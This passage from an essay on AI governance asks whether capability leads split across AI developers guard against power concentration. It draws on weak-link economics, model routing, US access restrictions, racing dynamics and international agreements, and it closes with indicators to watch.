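| Mostly the weaker ability | −1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6 | 9 |
| The average | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| The stronger ability counts for more | 2 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6 | 9 |
| The best ability | +∞ | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 |

R is the most powerful single developer whenever η is below 1, and P and Q are whenever it is above 1.

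Jones wanted to explain why the richest countries have more than 50 times the income per person of the poorest. A textile factory needs raw materials, machines, electricity, trained workers and licences, and a serious problem with any one can stop production. Jones built on work by the economist Michael Kremer, who illustrated such weak links with the inexpensive rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger and killed its crew of seven. An earlier version of Jones' paper, *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, also covers the opposite case. Consumers can easily substitute one finished product for another, so national income depends disproportionately on whatever the economy produces best.

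Taking over a country is probably more like running the factory. It requires planning, weapons, loyal supporters and secure computers, and a failure in any of them could ruin the attempt. P and Q can each achieve only 3 alone but 9 together, so each needs the other and can stop the project by refusing to help. This is the best case for split leads. Watching only the leaders would still be dangerous, because R is the developer most able to act alone and it leads in neither domain.

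Attacks are closer to the other end of the scale, because an attacker needs to break only one of a defender's links. Jones concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that weak links slow down AI's benefits but may speed up its risks. Someone with an AI that was superhuman at software engineering could do great harm by hacking the financial system or a virology laboratory. P would not need Q's help for that, so a split frontier could leave two developers able to do serious damage. Governing a country takes much more than hacking a bank, so split leads should protect us better against a takeover than against sabotage or blackmail that threatens sabotage.

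A weak domain also holds a developer back only if the developer can't get help elsewhere. A company whose AI is bad at law can hire lawyers or download an open-weight model. Suppose a free model scores 7 in both domains. P then has 9 and 7, Q has 7 and 9, and R has 7 and 7. If the weakest ability determines the overall result, all three reach 7, and P and Q would gain only two points by working together, compared with six before. Good open-weight models therefore spread power more widely, but they also reduce the specialists' need for each other.

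### Can one developer get ahead everywhere?

Domain leads in 2026 often lasted only weeks or months, which suggests that rivals would have time to respond. An article from the Lowy Institute applies similar reasoning to countries. Chinese developers are close enough behind that the United States might not keep a monopoly unless superintelligence immediately gave it a decisive advantage.

Weak links, the tasks that hold back total output, could give rivals more time. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy in which even unlimited output of every task but one can't raise total output beyond what the last task allows. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, Jones and Tonetti project that US growth will reach only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy grow like the computer industry, growth explodes, but only around 2060, once machines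 have taken over the last weak links. A developer far ahead in AI research might likewise have to wait years for factories and clinical trials.

These dates depend on how soon AI can do the hardest tasks. A post on the blog Bayesian Investor (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones' fastest scenario, because its author expects earlier automation. A developer that wanted control would also need to automate only the tasks required to take it, not the whole economy. The growth projections therefore give only weak reassurance that power will stay divided.

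A lead could also compound. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses the possibility that a small early lead in AI grows much larger, perhaps becoming a "decisive strategic advantage" that would let a country secure the outcomes it wants indefinitely. If AI research speeds up as models improve, a rival that stays three months behind can still fall further behind in capability. Suppose P's strong domain is AI research, and P can use it to gain one point a month in the other domain. After six months P has 9 in both. Q has those six months to catch up in AI research, improve further in its own domain, or use its present lead to stop P.

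Q may not know that the six months have started, because a developer can have a broad lead in models it hasn't released. At the recent pace of progress on the ECI, a model three months ahead of the public frontier would score about 3.5 points higher, a gap as large as many of the domain leads that make the public frontier look split. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in *Import AI 467* that OpenAI used an internal version of Astra, then its next major model, to solve ten open problems in mathematics and computer science.

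Rivals also have unreleased models, so the hidden gap between developers is probably smaller than any one developer's hidden progress. JS Denain of Epoch AI told Lambert in September that he doubted people at OpenAI or Anthropic were seeing something specific that should alarm them much more than the public evidence does. He added that he didn't have full information and that companies might see early signs of acceleration in internal measures such as training efficiency.

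Even if no developer can get ahead in every domain by itself, P and Q could merge, make a secret agreement or come under one government's command. Together they would have 9 in each domain and would beat R under every rule in the table. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are all American, so one government may have access to nearly all of the leads even when they are split between companies.

### Using several developers' models together

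Customers can combine developers' strengths without the developers merging. A company that uses OpenAI's models for mathematics and Anthropic's for web pages gets a better capability profile than either developer offers alone. Governments can do the same, so the best performance available to them may be better than any one developer's.

Choosing the right model for each question could raise scores substantially, but this gain is hard to obtain. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine developers. On a mixture of fairly easy tests, the best single model got 92.3% of the questions right. Someone who always chose a model that answered correctly, when there was one, would have scored 96.7%. On a harder exam, perfect choices would have raised the score from 85% to 97%.

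Real routers, which are programs that choose a model for each question, captured almost none of this gain. Chen tried four on the easier mixture. The best captured 9% of the possible gain, which could easily be chance, and two did worse than using the best model every time. The fourth, a language model given a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the same model. Chen attributes these results to questions containing few clues about which model will answer correctly when the best ones disagree.

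Models from different developers also tend to fail on the same questions. On the easier tests, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 if they came from different developers and 0.53 if they came from the same one, so adding a second developer made the errors only slightly more varied. In a larger comparison, all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no system that chooses among their answers could have solved those 17.

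These tests consist of short questions in subjects where the strongest models are all good. Customers can choose more easily when one developer has a large lead in a whole domain, as ByteDance and Alibaba had over American developers in video generation. A customer with a reliable way to check answers, such as a program that verifies proofs, can also ask every model and keep an answer that passes. That would capture the whole gain, but the customer would pay for all the models.

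Customers also lose the combined frontier if they lose access to its parts. AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that on 12 June, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users after the US government, citing national security, ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals. Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate.

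The suspension lasted several weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, because officials found it had similar capabilities. A foreign government that used both companies to avoid depending on either would have faced restrictions at both.

Companies can also restrict access for their own reasons. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations warns that weaker states could lose access to models in a dispute over taxes or content moderation. Anthropic already blocks Fable 5 from helping to build frontier language models, so a rival can't buy its full ability in the domain where a lead is most likely to compound. An open-weight model that a government has already downloaded is a safer fallback, even if it is months behind.

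### Racing and agreements

The competition that keeps power divided can also make developers hurry. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that asks the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories say every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, but they don't ask for an immediate slowdown. Clark reprints the statement in full.

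Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone might be safer if all the developers slowed down, but any developer that slowed down alone would risk losing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that pacing development as models get more capable was probably in everyone's interest. Anthropic had called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause.

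The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and senior scientists at several companies, so the statement is good evidence that close competition discourages restraint. It doesn't show that split leads make the problem worse, because developers that were equal in every domain would face the same pressure. Direct evidence on whether they do is lacking, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides.

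Split leads could intensify racing because nobody has a large enough overall lead to slow down and work on safety. Forethought argues that the bigger a country's lead, the less reason it has to race. Separate races also give developers and governments more reasons to hurry. But losing one race is less frightening to a developer that is ahead in another, and competition can push companies to make safer products if customers can tell which products are safer.

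Split leads might also reduce the risk of war. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that rival states might attack first if one project seemed close to taking over the world. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes the fear behind such an attack, that a country with a decisive advantage would use it to destroy others. Governments would probably be less desperate if leads were split, although developers would probably hurry more.

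Split leads make narrow agreements between developers harder to reach but could make broad ones easier. Suppose P leads in cybersecurity and Q leads in biology. A freeze on cybersecurity work alone would preserve P's lead, so Q has a reason to refuse it, and P has the same reason to refuse a freeze on biology alone. If they freeze both, each gives up the chance to catch up in one domain but keeps its lead in the other. A developer that trailed its rival in both domains would get no such compensation from a freeze.

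A broad agreement would be difficult to enforce. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines how special hardware could help states keep such an agreement. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be relatively feasible. Limits on capabilities would more reliably prevent one state from getting ahead, but they would need tests that nobody could cheat. A cap on total computing power also lets each side choose how to use its allowance, so P could move all of its computing power from mathematics to cybersecurity without breaking the agreement.

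### What would strengthen or weaken the argument?

| What to watch | Stronger if | Weaker if |
|---|---|---|
| Leads in AI research and cybersecurity | Different developers hold them over many releases | One developer holds both and its margins grow |
| Rivals' response to a new ability | They match it within months, even as AI does more of the research | They take longer each time |
| Unreleased models | Independent tests find the same split as public rankings | One developer is ahead in every important domain |
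| Customers' use of several developers | It gives them much more than the best single developer does | The gains stay small, or governments cut off several developers at once |
| Developers' independence | They expose each other's failures | They merge, or one government directs them all |

Tests of unreleased models would be the most informative. An outside evaluator could test every developer's best internal model on the same day, with the same harness and computing budget, and publish only whether one developer was ahead in all the important domains. That would reveal a hidden broad lead without disclosing how the models work.
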